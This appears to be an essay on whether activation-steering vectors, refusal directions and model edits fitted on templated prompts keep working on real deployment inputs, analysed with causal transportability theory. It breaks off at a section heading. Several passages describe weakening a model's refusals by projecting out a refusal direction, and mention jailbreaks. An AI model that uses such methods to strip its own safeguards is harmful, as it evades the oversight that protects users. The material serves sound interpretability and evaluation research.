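# When Steering and Editing Interventions Fitted on Templated Prompts Keep Working on Real Inputs

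## Interventions fitted on templates and the inputs they meet in use

An intervention on a language model changes numbers inside the model, either its weights or its activations, to alter its behaviour. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the model computes activations anew for each input. Researchers use interventions to make a model flatter its users less, replace a fact it has stored, or change how often it refuses requests. They mostly fit and test interventions on short prompts in one fixed format, but people who deploy the model then rely on them for inputs that look quite different.

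In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector to make Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat refuse more often. They used 408 questions written by GPT-4, each with a refusing and a complying answer under the labels (A) and (B). They ran the model on every question twice, once with each letter at the end, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states. On 50 further questions in the same format, adding the vector raised the average probability of the refusing letter from 0.74 to 0.89. They then removed the answer options and let the model reply in its own words, as it would in a chat window. GPT-4 rated those replies for refusal on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.62 both with and without the vector.

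Other vectors in the same study behaved differently. The vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised both the letter score, from 0.64 to 0.91, and the free-text rating, from 2.82 to 4.70. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the letter score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the free-text rating from 0.58 to 1.26. These are averages over 50 prompts at a single strength. At double strength, one published sample does show the refusal vector affecting free text. When asked about its favourite planet, the model replied that it had no personal preferences. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the published vectors on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, with three other models as judges, and found the same split between the two measures. The refusal vector again gave a large gain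 on the two-option questions and none in free text, while the sycophancy vector again worked only in free text.

### What each intervention changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each vector, computed from that token and the ones before it. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models used in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's activation at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

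A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtained such a vector from a single pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the activation of the second from that of the first. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise:

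v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here pᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ⁺ the answer letter that matches the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ the other letter, and N the number of questions. The function a gives the activation at one chosen layer, at the position of the letter. This is the mean-difference formula. When the model later runs on a new input, the researchers replace the activation h at that layer:

h → h + αv

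α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, added it only at the last token position.

How well adding v works depends on where v came from, even though the addition step is the same for any v. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the texts and token positions from which they read the activations. Across three models, the average success rate ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

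A model edit changes a model's weights with the aim of altering one fact without affecting the rest of its behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that adjusts one weight matrix in a middle layer, so that the internal vector for a subject such as the Space Needle leads to Paris instead of Seattle. The paper counted an edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, both on the prompt used for the edit and on paraphrases of it, while similar subjects kept their old answers.

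A refusal direction is a direction in activation space along which a model's tendency to decline requests rises or falls. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one by subtracting the mean activation over 32 benign prompts from the mean over 32 prompts that a model ought to decline. Adding the direction to the model's activations strengthens refusal. Removing it, by replacing each activation x with x − (x·r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length one, weakens refusal. The intervention succeeds if refusals of harmful requests change as intended and the model still answers harmless ones. The second condition is hard to meet, because in these experiments steering more strongly toward refusal also raised refusals of harmless requests.

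### What the testbeds look like

A templated testbed is a set of prompts used to fit and score an intervention. Researchers make the prompts by filling slots in fixed sentence patterns or by having a machine write them in one format. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built an early and much-copied example for *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, predicts which of two people receives something. They wrote fifteen sentence patterns, each in two name orders, and filled them from lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Their interventions replaced the activations of individual model components with averages over similar sentences.

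Fact editing also relies on templates. Meng and colleagues assembled a collection of 21,919 records, each built by putting a subject into a fill-in-the-blank pattern. The paraphrases in each record come from the same stock of hand-written patterns, so even the test of whether an edit survives rewording uses templated prompts. For behaviour questions, Tan and colleagues mainly used a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 items for each trait.

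Refusal research relies on lists of harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues used a machine to write 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and matched each with a random harmless instruction. They used these pairs to fit a detector that controls when refusal is switched on. They fitted the refusal vector on different data: 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 stock openings of a refusing or complying reply, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, each a single message under the same stock instruction, "You are a helpful assistant."

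| Testbed | Sample | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object sentences | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" |
| Two-option behaviour questions | "How can I plagiarize an essay without it being detected by plagiarism checkers?" Option (A) suggests rewording; option (B) declines | The probability of the letter that matches the behaviour |
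| Fill-in-the-blank facts | "LeBron James plays the sport of" | Whether the new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Harmful and harmless requests | "Make fun of my Muslim classmate." beside "Give me a list of world religions." | The share of each list that the model declines |

One good reason to fit interventions on templated prompts is control. In a two-option question, the paired prompts differ in a single letter, so topic, phrasing and length cancel when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. Tan and colleagues also randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, to avoid extracting a vector for the letter "A".

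Aligned tokens make it meaningful to average activations at a given position. Wang and colleagues chose only names, places and objects that are one token long, so the sixth token, for example, plays the same grammatical role in every prompt built from a given pattern. With free-form sentences, the same average would mix verbs with names.

Logit differences are easier to compute than judgments of free text. Each takes one run of the model and no reader, so Wang and colleagues could average theirs over 100,000 sentences. To judge free text, Gao and colleagues needed three model judges for 918 replies, and human annotators to check the judges on 180 of them. But scores that are easy to compute can be very crude. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) split twenty pairs of harmful and harmless instructions into ten for fitting and ten for evaluation. It measured refusal before the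 model produced any tokens, by comparing the probabilities of five openers such as "Sorry" and "I" with those of five others such as "Sure" and "Here". Because "I" is on the refusal list, a reply that begins "I would be glad to help" counts towards refusal.

### What deployment changes

Deployment is the use of a model on real inputs, with its actual system prompts, tools, conversation histories and users. Much of what a testbed holds fixed for control varies in deployment. Users do not supply lettered options. They misspell words, paste in whole documents, and put the request in the middle. They also write in many languages, while the samples above are all in English.

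The context around the request also changes. An operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. Tan and colleagues expected steering vectors to be applied with system and user prompts other than those used to extract them. By the twentieth message, the model is also processing the nineteen before it, including its own replies. If it works as an agent, it also reads the output of tools it calls, such as a search engine or a file system.

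Changes of this kind can shift a model's activations by a large amount. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests that arrive in ordinary chat with requests that the model handles through tools. The average activations for these two channels were further apart than those for harmful and benign requests. A refusal direction derived from chat prompts would therefore have to work on tool requests whose activations have shifted by more than the distance between harmful and benign requests.

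The output changes as well. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, listed four ways in which the usual tests of edited facts depart from ordinary question answering:

- The test gives the model the bare question, where a real prompt would carry instructions or other context.
- While the model answers, the test feeds it the correct tokens so far, a practice known as teacher forcing. A wrong first word therefore cannot lead the rest of the answer astray.
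- The test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and so hides anything false that the model would have added.
- Scoring counts matching tokens, which gives partial credit to wrong answers.

The second and third depend on knowing the right answer in advance, and in deployment nobody supplies it.

Steering has a similar gap between templates and use. The score on a two-option question depends on one token, but in a 300-token reply the vector acts 300 times, and each altered token becomes part of the input for the next. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger steering strengths degraded text quality, which the probability of an answer letter doesn't measure.

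Free-text prompts can still differ from the inputs a model receives in deployment. For six of their seven behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues made the open-ended prompts by deleting the options from held-out two-option questions. Methods intended for deployment may also be fitted on templates. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) fits its vectors on prompts in which the model's reply is "My answer:" followed by "Yes" or "No".

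### The average effect of an intervention

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies notation from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, to language models, with refusal as the example. The expression p(refusal | h) is the probability of refusal among inputs on which the activation equals h. The expression p(refusal | do(h := h*)) is the probability of refusal when someone sets the activation to h*, whatever the input, and lets the rest of the computation run. The two can differ if an earlier layer drives both the activation and the refusal, because the activation will then predict refusal, but changing it may do nothing. Only an experiment that changes the activation measures the second probability. Joshi and colleagues limit the conclusions from such an experiment to the conditions tested, so it does not show that the effect will hold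 for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

In this notation, steering is do(h := h + αv). Let Y(x) be the score on input x without the intervention, for example 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The average effect over a set of inputs S is then

(1/|S|) Σ [ Y(x) under do(h := h + αv) − Y(x) ]

where the sum runs over every x in S and |S| is the number of inputs. When a paper reports that a vector raised refusal by so many points, it is reporting this quantity, with the testbed as S.

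A steering vector's average effect depends on the set of inputs as well as on the vector. Suppose a vector raises the refusal rate by 0.4 on bare one-sentence requests and lowers it by 0.1 on requests inside long conversations. A testbed of bare requests gives an average effect of 0.4. In a deployment where four requests in five arrive in long conversations, the average is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1, which is zero. Predicting this from the mix of requests requires having measured the effect on both kinds. If Y also changes, from the probability of a letter to the content of a reply, knowing the mix does not help until someone has established how the two scores are related.

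We call the testbed the source and the deployment the target. An effect measured in the source supports a definite conclusion about the effect in the target only if certain assumptions hold and we know certain facts about the target. Causal inference has a tool for working out which assumptions and facts are needed, the selection diagram, a graph that marks each mechanism that may differ between the two settings.

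## When a measured effect may be carried to another population

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles (the source) and find that a treatment works. Doctors in New York (the target) want to know what the treatment would do there, but they can only observe New Yorkers, not run a trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the trial and the observations together determine the answer.

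External validity is the extent to which an effect measured in one setting holds in another. The American psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley raised the question in 1963, and later work mostly listed threats, or reasons a result might not carry over. *Generalizing Experimental Findings* (Pearl, 2015) gives two typical ones. People who volunteer for a trial may be responding to payments that ordinary patients never receive. After health insurance coverage expands, the people who seek treatment may no longer resemble those the trial sampled.

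Instead of lists of threats, Pearl and Bareinboim wanted "licensing assumptions", formal conditions under which a researcher may use a result elsewhere. They suggest that such conditions were rare because a researcher who cites threats looks prudent, while one who states an assumption seems to endorse it. The more explicit the assumption, the easier it is for critics to imagine a case in which it fails. Stating it precisely also requires a formal language for the differences between populations, which did not exist until causal graphs came into use. Researchers therefore tended to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", as Pearl and Bareinboim put it. Unlike a list of threats, however long, an explicit assumption settles whether a particular result may be used in a particular place, for anyone who accepts the assumption.

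### Selection diagrams

The analysis starts with a causal graph, in which each variable is a node with an arrow running to it from each of its direct causes. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. If a hidden factor affects two variables, a dashed arc joins them. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

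Let X be the treatment and Y the outcome. The operation do(x) sets X to x regardless of its usual causes, so it deletes the arrows into X in the graph. A randomised trial does the same in practice, because it assigns the treatment by coin toss, regardless of a person's age or health.

A selection diagram adds the differences between two populations to this graph. The researcher builds it in three steps:

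1. Draw one causal graph that fits both populations.
2. Ask of each variable whether its mechanism might differ between them, either in the function or in the distribution of the background factors.
3. Wherever it might, add an extra node, called an S-node, with an arrow into that variable.

An S-node stands for whatever makes a variable's mechanism differ between the two populations. A researcher can add one on suspicion alone, without knowing the cause or size of the difference. Leaving one out requires a stronger assumption, that both populations share the mechanism. A researcher who adds an S-node to every variable treats the populations as sharing no mechanisms, and must learn the effect from the target population alone.

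A star marks quantities in the target, so P*(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if everyone in New York received treatment x. Pearl and Bareinboim call this effect transportable if the trial results and the observations from both cities uniquely determine its value in every pair of models that fits the diagram.

### When a difference can reach the outcome

A difference between the populations matters if it is still connected to the outcome once the researcher holds certain variables fixed, for example by comparing only people of the same age. Researchers can check this from the graph alone using a rule called d-separation. They trace every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether something on each path blocks it.

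Holding a variable fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it. If age affects health and health affects survival, then among people in equal health, age gives no further information about survival along that path. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A collider blocks the path unless we hold fixed either the collider or something it affects. For example, the result of one coin toss doesn't help predict the result of another. But if we learn that at least one of the two coins landed tails, then seeing heads on the first shows that the second is tails.

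Two nodes are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then statistically independent given the variables held fixed. A set of variables Z is S-admissible if holding Z and X fixed separates Y from all the S-nodes, in the graph without arrows into X. For such a set,

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

In words, people with the same z respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations.

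### Age, language skill and a disease marker

In the simplest of Pearl and Bareinboim's three examples, the trial estimates the effect for each age group, and New Yorkers turn out to be older than the people in the trial. Let Z be age. It affects both who seeks treatment and how they fare. The researchers assume that only the age distribution differs between the cities, so the diagram has a single S-node, pointing to Z. Once randomisation has removed the arrow from age to treatment, the only path from S to Y is S → Z → Y. Holding age fixed blocks it, so age is S-admissible and

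P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a census of New York. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 for the young and by 0.30 for the old. In a trial that is half young and half old, the average effect is 0.20. In a city where 80 percent of people are old, the average effect is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26.

Demographers have reweighted by age in this way since the eighteenth century. The selection diagram adds the condition that makes this valid, which is that no S-node points to the outcome Y. If New York's hospitals also gave worse aftercare, an S-node would point to Y, and the age-weighted figure could be wrong even if the census is accurate. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every age group in the target occurs in the source. If the trial enrolled nobody over 70, reweighting cannot recover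 the effect for that age group.

In the next example nobody records age, and the trial records language skill instead. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it rises with age. New Yorkers have greater language skill than the people in the trial, and the right correction depends on the reason for that difference.

Suppose the effects are the same, half the trial's participants are still young, and 80 percent of the old and 20 percent of the young in Los Angeles are fluent. Four in five fluent participants are then old, so the measured effect is 0.26 among the fluent and 0.14 among everyone else. In New York, 68 percent of people are fluent. Reweighting these effects by fluency, as one would by age, gives a predicted effect of 0.68 × 0.26 + 0.32 × 0.14, or about 0.22.

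That prediction is wrong under either of two explanations for the 68 percent:

- New York has the same age mix, but its young people learn earlier, and 56 percent of them are fluent. The effect is still 0.20. The S-node points to skill, which is a collider on the path S → skill ← age → Y. The path is blocked as long as the researchers leave skill alone, and adjusting for skill opens it.
- New York is 80 percent old, and fluency at each age is the same as in Los Angeles. The effect is 0.26. The S-node points to age, and holding skill fixed does not block S → age → Y. Someone has to measure age.

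The reason is that age, not skill, determines how people respond. Pearl and Bareinboim write the effect among New Yorkers with skill z as

P*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P*(age | z)

This matches the Los Angeles figure only if equally skilled people have the same ages in both cities, which is false under both explanations. We can't tell which explanation is true from data on treatment, outcome and skill, since age is missing from them. Pearl concludes that balancing the measured differences between two populations does not work as a general method, because the same difference can require different corrections depending on its cause.

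In the last example Z is a marker that the treatment itself changes, such as cholesterol level. The drug affects heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly by other routes. After the trial, manufacturers start selling other products that lower cholesterol, so the same drug now leaves patients with different levels. Here the source and target are the same place at different times. The S-node points to the marker, and holding the marker and the treatment fixed separates it from the outcome. The marker is therefore S-admissible, but the weights change:

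P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The right weights are how common each marker level would be if everyone took the drug, P*(z | do(x)). P*(z), which the age example used, would be wrong here because it mixes people who take the drug with people who don't. If no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their marker level, the weights can be found by observation alone, because P*(z | do(x)) then equals P*(z | x), the distribution of marker levels among people who already take the drug.

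For example, suppose 10 percent of treated patients with a low marker fall ill, and 40 percent of those with a high marker do. In the trial, 30 percent of treated patients had a high marker, so 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 19 percent fell ill. If only 10 percent of treated patients in the new population have a high marker, the same calculation gives 13 percent. The researchers then repeat the calculation for untreated patients, using that group's own shares of low and high markers, and take the difference between the two results.

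This reasoning would fail if a hidden factor, such as diet, affected both the marker and the outcome. The marker would then be a collider on the path S → marker ← diet → Y, and holding it fixed would open that path.

Many statisticians avoid variables that the treatment affects because they rely on a different condition, S-ignorability, which requires that the outcome a person would have under treatment x be independent of the population, given Z. This is the same as S-admissibility for variables fixed before treatment, but the two conditions can differ for variables the treatment affects. In Pearl's example, education and training both raise skill, skill alone determines salary, and populations differ in how much training people get. If an experimenter assigns people to x years of education and they then reach skill level z, their salaries don't depend on their training, so skill is S-admissible.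 But for people who have skill level z today, the salary they would have earned with x years of education does depend on their training, because training affects the skill they would have reached. S-ignorability therefore fails, and a researcher who insisted on it would give up on an effect that can be estimated from the data.

### Direct and trivial transportability

The marker formula combines two simple cases. An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, so the trial result needs no adjustment. This holds for P(y | do(x), z) in the marker example, and for the overall effect when the only difference is that New York's young people learn the language earlier. It also holds when the only S-node points to the treatment. If New Yorkers are keener than Angelenos to take a drug, for example, that doesn't change what the drug does, and randomisation removes the difference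 anyway.

An effect is trivially transportable if observations from the target population alone are enough to compute it. In the marker example, this holds for P*(z | do(x)). In the diagram X → Y ← S, with no hidden factors, it holds for the whole effect. The outcome mechanism may differ between the populations in any way, but P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x), so the doctors can compare treated and untreated New Yorkers directly.

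### A diagram in which no transport is possible

Adding one hidden factor to that last diagram makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose an unmeasured gene, for example, affects both whether people take the treatment and their outcome, while an S-node still points to the outcome. Observing New Yorkers isn't enough to isolate the treatment's effect because treated and untreated people differ in the gene, and the trial's result may not carry over because the outcome mechanism may differ between the cities.

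Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that no combination of the two helps. They built two models that agree on all the available data and disagree on the answer. Here is their construction as a story about genes. Half of all people carry the gene, and left to themselves, people take the treatment exactly when they carry it. In Los Angeles, people fall ill if their treatment doesn't match their gene, meaning carriers who go without and non-carriers who take it. The models differ only in New York:

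- In model 1 the rule is reversed, and people fall ill when treatment and gene match.
- In model 2 everyone falls ill.

Without intervention, people always match, so under both models observers see nobody ill in Los Angeles and everybody ill in New York. Half of the participants in the Los Angeles trial also fall ill under both models. But if everyone in New York took the treatment, half would fall ill under model 1 and everyone would under model 2. Because the available data are the same under both models, no formula based on them can be right in every case that fits the diagram. A larger trial in Los Angeles would not help. The researchers need an experiment in New York, a measurement of the gene, or another assumption.

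### What the completeness results establish

For larger graphs, researchers use the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, recounts having developed in 1995. Each rule allows one change to a probability expression if a particular d-separation holds:

- adding or dropping an observation
- exchanging an action for an observation
- adding or dropping an action

To carry an effect over, the researcher starts from P(y | do(x), s) and rewrites it until no term contains both a do-operator and S. The researcher then estimates the terms with a do-operator from the source trial and the terms with S from observations in the target population.

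Someone who fails to derive a formula for carrying an effect to another population might just lack the skill to find it. Bareinboim and Pearl developed an algorithm that determines whether a formula exists. It breaks the effect into smaller pieces and looks for a direct or trivial way to transport each one. If it reaches a piece that has neither, it stops and returns the part of the graph responsible, which they call an s-hedge. They proved that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. The algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, and so do the three rules of the do-calculus. A negative answer therefore means that no other analysis of the same data will succeed without a further assumption.

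A positive answer can also save work. For one larger diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim derive the formula

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

A researcher can see before collecting any data that the target study needs to measure only the distribution of t and how z depends on w. Two other variables in the diagram don't need to be measured in either population.

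All these proofs assume the diagram is correct. If the researcher leaves out a necessary S-node, the algorithm will return a formula that looks just as valid but may be wrong.

### Combining several studies

Two studies can sometimes determine an effect that neither determines alone. In Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, a drug X affects survival Y only through a biomarker Z. City a shares with the target the way the drug changes the biomarker, but not the way the biomarker affects survival. City b shares only the latter. The target effect takes one link from each:

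P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P⁽ᵃ⁾(z | do(x)) P⁽ᵇ⁾(y | do(z))

City A must randomise the drug, and city B must randomise the biomarker. The paper gives an algorithm for any number of sources and proves that the algorithm is complete.

In practice, each place may be able to randomise only some of the variables. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, extended the completeness proof to that case. In one of their examples, one place can run experiments only on diet and another only on a biomarker, but the effect of cholesterol on heart failure in the target can still be computed. *Symmetries and Causality* (September 2026) still uses these definitions, restating both the selection diagram and the version for many sources with limited experiments.

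Ordinary meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the effects that different studies found. Pearl describes this as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The criticism is fair when the studied populations differ from the target population in ways that change the effect. Averaging is appropriate when every study estimates the same quantity and their results differ only by chance, and Pearl accepts it then.

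### Objections to the diagrams

The method requires the researcher to know the causal graph and where the populations might differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a graph for one population, but they argue that any attempt to justify using a result elsewhere depends on such knowledge, whether or not the researcher writes it down. They add that any causal conclusion from observational data needs similar judgments. Their reply shows that other methods have the same problem, but it doesn't help a researcher who lacks the knowledge. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) tries to reduce the knowledge required with a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets when the graph is unknown. For a language model, the architecture gives part of the graph.

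Another objection is that the theory is too pessimistic, because it treats every variable as a possible effect modifier, a feature of the person or setting that changes the size or sign of the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim call this "worst case analysis" and say that researchers who assume more, for instance that the effects of two causes add up, can carry over more results.

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, think that assuming the worst case rules out too many predictions. To use an S-admissible set of pretreatment variables, researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, including causes that have nothing to do with the treatment. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population differs in some unmeasured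 cause of heart disease, such as diet, an S-node points to the outcome and the trial can't be used to predict the effect in that population, even though most people would expect homeopathy to do nothing there either.

### Assuming that the effect is constant on some scale

Medical researchers have long used an alternative, which Huitfeldt and colleagues discuss. They assume that the treatment changes similar people's outcomes by the same amount in both populations, rather than that the outcomes themselves are the same. They then need to account only for what changes the size of the effect. For example, the side effects of codeine depend on a gene that helps break the drug down, and variants of that gene are not equally common in Norway and Japan. The risk ratio, the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, might still be the same for Norwegians and Japanese who have the same variant.

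This assumption is weaker, but using it requires knowing the outcomes of untreated people in the target population. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) shows that with this information, a constant effect within groups is enough to compute the target population's effect on any of the usual scales, including the odds ratio, which is not a weighted average of the group effects.

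The difficulty is that an effect which is constant on one scale usually varies on another. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5 percent of those assigned to play die, against 1 percent of those who don't play. In New York nobody plays, and 5 percent die. What would the death rate be if everyone in New York had to play? The answer depends on which effect one assumes to be constant:

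| Scale assumed constant | Value in Los Angeles | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 16.5 percentage points | 21.5% |
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 87.5% |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 52.5% |
| Survival ratio | 5/6 | 20.8% |

The survival ratio, the survival rate of players divided by that of non-players, gives the right answer because one of the revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. Five-sixths of the people who would otherwise have lived therefore survive the game.

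A selection diagram with only X, Y and an S-node at Y gives no prediction here, because there are no players in New York to observe. Cinelli and Pearl therefore split the causes of death into poor health H and bad luck in the game B, and let the S-node point only to H. They also specify that a person dies if H occurs, or if the person plays and B occurs. Among people who would have lived without playing, the risk from the game is then the same in both cities. In the Los Angeles data, this risk is (0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/6. The predicted death rate in New York if everyone played is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6 = 20.8 percent.

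The calculation assumes that luck is independent of health, that revolvers in both cities have the same number of chambers, and that playing never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. Cinelli and Pearl also derive bounds for cases where the last assumption is in doubt. With the same figures, New York's death rate falls between 16.8 and 20.8 percent, which excludes the predictions from the risk ratio and the odds ratio.

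Huitfeldt and colleagues use similar reasoning to suggest a rule of thumb, which is to use the survival ratio for treatments that cause an outcome and the risk ratio for treatments that prevent it. The rule applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, and it can be badly wrong if the treatment harms some people and protects others. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) makes a case for the risk difference, the only common measure that separates the effect from the baseline for both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. The risk difference can still vary between populations. In the roulette example, it falls from 16.5 points in Los Angeles to 15.8 in New York, because fewer New Yorkers would have lived without the game. Colnet and colleagues also show that the variables a researcher must adjust for depend on the scale and on whether outcomes or effects are carried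 over.

Assuming a constant effect is therefore also a licensing assumption, and it needs to be justified just as omitting an S-node does. In the roulette example, the mechanism of a revolver justifies it. For most treatments nobody knows the mechanism that well, and the best evidence comes from measuring the same effect in many places, as development economists have done. If the effect is constant on some scale across very different places, a researcher has reason to expect the same effect on that scale in the next place, provided it resembles those already studied in whatever changes the effect.

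## A selection diagram for a language model

Researchers who study patients have to argue about which arrows belong in the causal graph, but those who study a language model know most of the arrows, because the program computes each layer from the one before it. This should make transport easier, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to work on it. They argue that when a model edit fails on new prompts, the failure is a predictable result of "unexamined transportability assumptions". They raise the same issue for steering, asking whether a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts will also work on other kinds of prompt, on other models and in deployment.

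Joshi and colleagues leave these as research questions, including whether transport criteria could predict in advance which prompts an edit will work on. They draw no selection diagram. The diagram below and the conclusions about it come from applying Pearl and Bareinboim's definitions to the way a model runs.

### The variables and the arrows

The diagram has five variables:

- C is the full context, meaning every token the model receives, including the system prompt, earlier messages, documents and tool results.
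- X is the intervention, for example the strength of a steering vector, with zero for no steering.
- H is the set of activations at the layer where the researcher intervenes.
- R is the reply.
- Y is the score that a person, a program or another model gives the reply.

The main chain is C → H → R → Y. Another arrow runs from X to H. An arrow also runs from C to R, because an intervention usually changes only some token positions, and the context also affects the reply through the others. The last arrow runs from C to Y, because a judge needs to see the request to tell whether the reply refuses it. No arrow points to X, because the researcher sets it without regard to the context. A model edit fits the same diagram, with X again pointing to H, because changing a weight matrix changes the activations computed with it.

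A reply has many tokens, and each one feeds into the next, so a complete diagram would repeat H and R for every token. The repetitions share the same weights and starting context, so the shorter diagram leads to the same conclusions.

An S-node represents the setting. Suppose a company deploys the model that researchers tested, with the same weights, rule for picking tokens and scoring. Users still write different prompts from researchers, so C is the only variable with an S-node pointing to it.

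### Why the full context is S-admissible

Every path from S to Y begins S → C and then continues along an arrow out of C. Holding C fixed blocks them all. The full context is therefore S-admissible, and

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | do(x), c) P*(c)

This is the formula for reweighting by age, with the whole context in place of age. The same model with the same vector gives the same distribution of replies to the same tokens, whether a researcher or a customer typed them, so under the theory, results can be transported from the researcher's prompts to the customer's.

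It does so because a model's only inputs are its context and the random numbers it uses to pick tokens, which don't depend on the context. A patient, by contrast, arrives with genes and habits that trials don't record, and these may affect both the treatment and the outcome.

The scoring has to meet the same condition. Suppose Y is the user's own satisfaction rating, and impatient users write shorter messages and give lower ratings. The context is then a collider on the path S → C ← impatience → Y, and holding it fixed opens that path. The same message may come from a different mix of patient and impatient users in the two settings, and they will rate the same reply differently. A judge who reads only the context and the reply avoids this problem.

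### Real contexts hardly ever occur in the testbed

The formula requires the effect on every context that users will send, but a testbed gives the effect only for the contexts it contains, so the source has no data for nearly every term in the sum. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts, and real contexts can run to thousands of tokens. A user's context might contain today's date, an operator's instructions and a pasted contract, and it will almost certainly match no prompt in the testbed.

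*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the same conflict in studies that compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't. The more characteristics researchers adjust for, the less likely they are to miss a factor that affects both treatment and outcome. But with enough characteristics, hardly anyone in one group has a counterpart in the other.

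Their mathematics gives a way to check overlap that also works for prompts. Under what they call strict overlap, each person, given their characteristics, has a probability of at least η of belonging to each of the two groups. They prove that no classifier can then tell the groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. For a language model, the two groups would be testbed prompts and real contexts, in equal numbers. If a classifier sorts them with 99.9 percent accuracy, η is at most 0.001, and some prompts must be about a thousand times as common in one setting as in the other. For two-option questions, a classifier that only searches for "(A)" and "(B)" would probably come close to that accuracy. Transport needs overlap in only one direction, because testbed prompts that no user sends are not a problem.

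*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines the transportable population as the part of the target that had some chance of entering the experiment, given the features that change the effect. That part doesn't depend on which features researchers measure, so they can't restore overlap by recording fewer of them. If agent turns respond differently to steering and the testbed contains none, its results don't cover agent turns, even if nobody labels them. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) makes the related point that researchers who carry results from teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for hospital type, because it separates the two settings completely. Researchers can't adjust for whether a prompt was made from a template for the same reason.

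The definition of the transportable population is also encouraging, because it requires overlap only in the effect modifiers. If a few features of the context determine how well steering works, and the testbed covers them, the exact wording doesn't matter.

### Prompt type as a proxy

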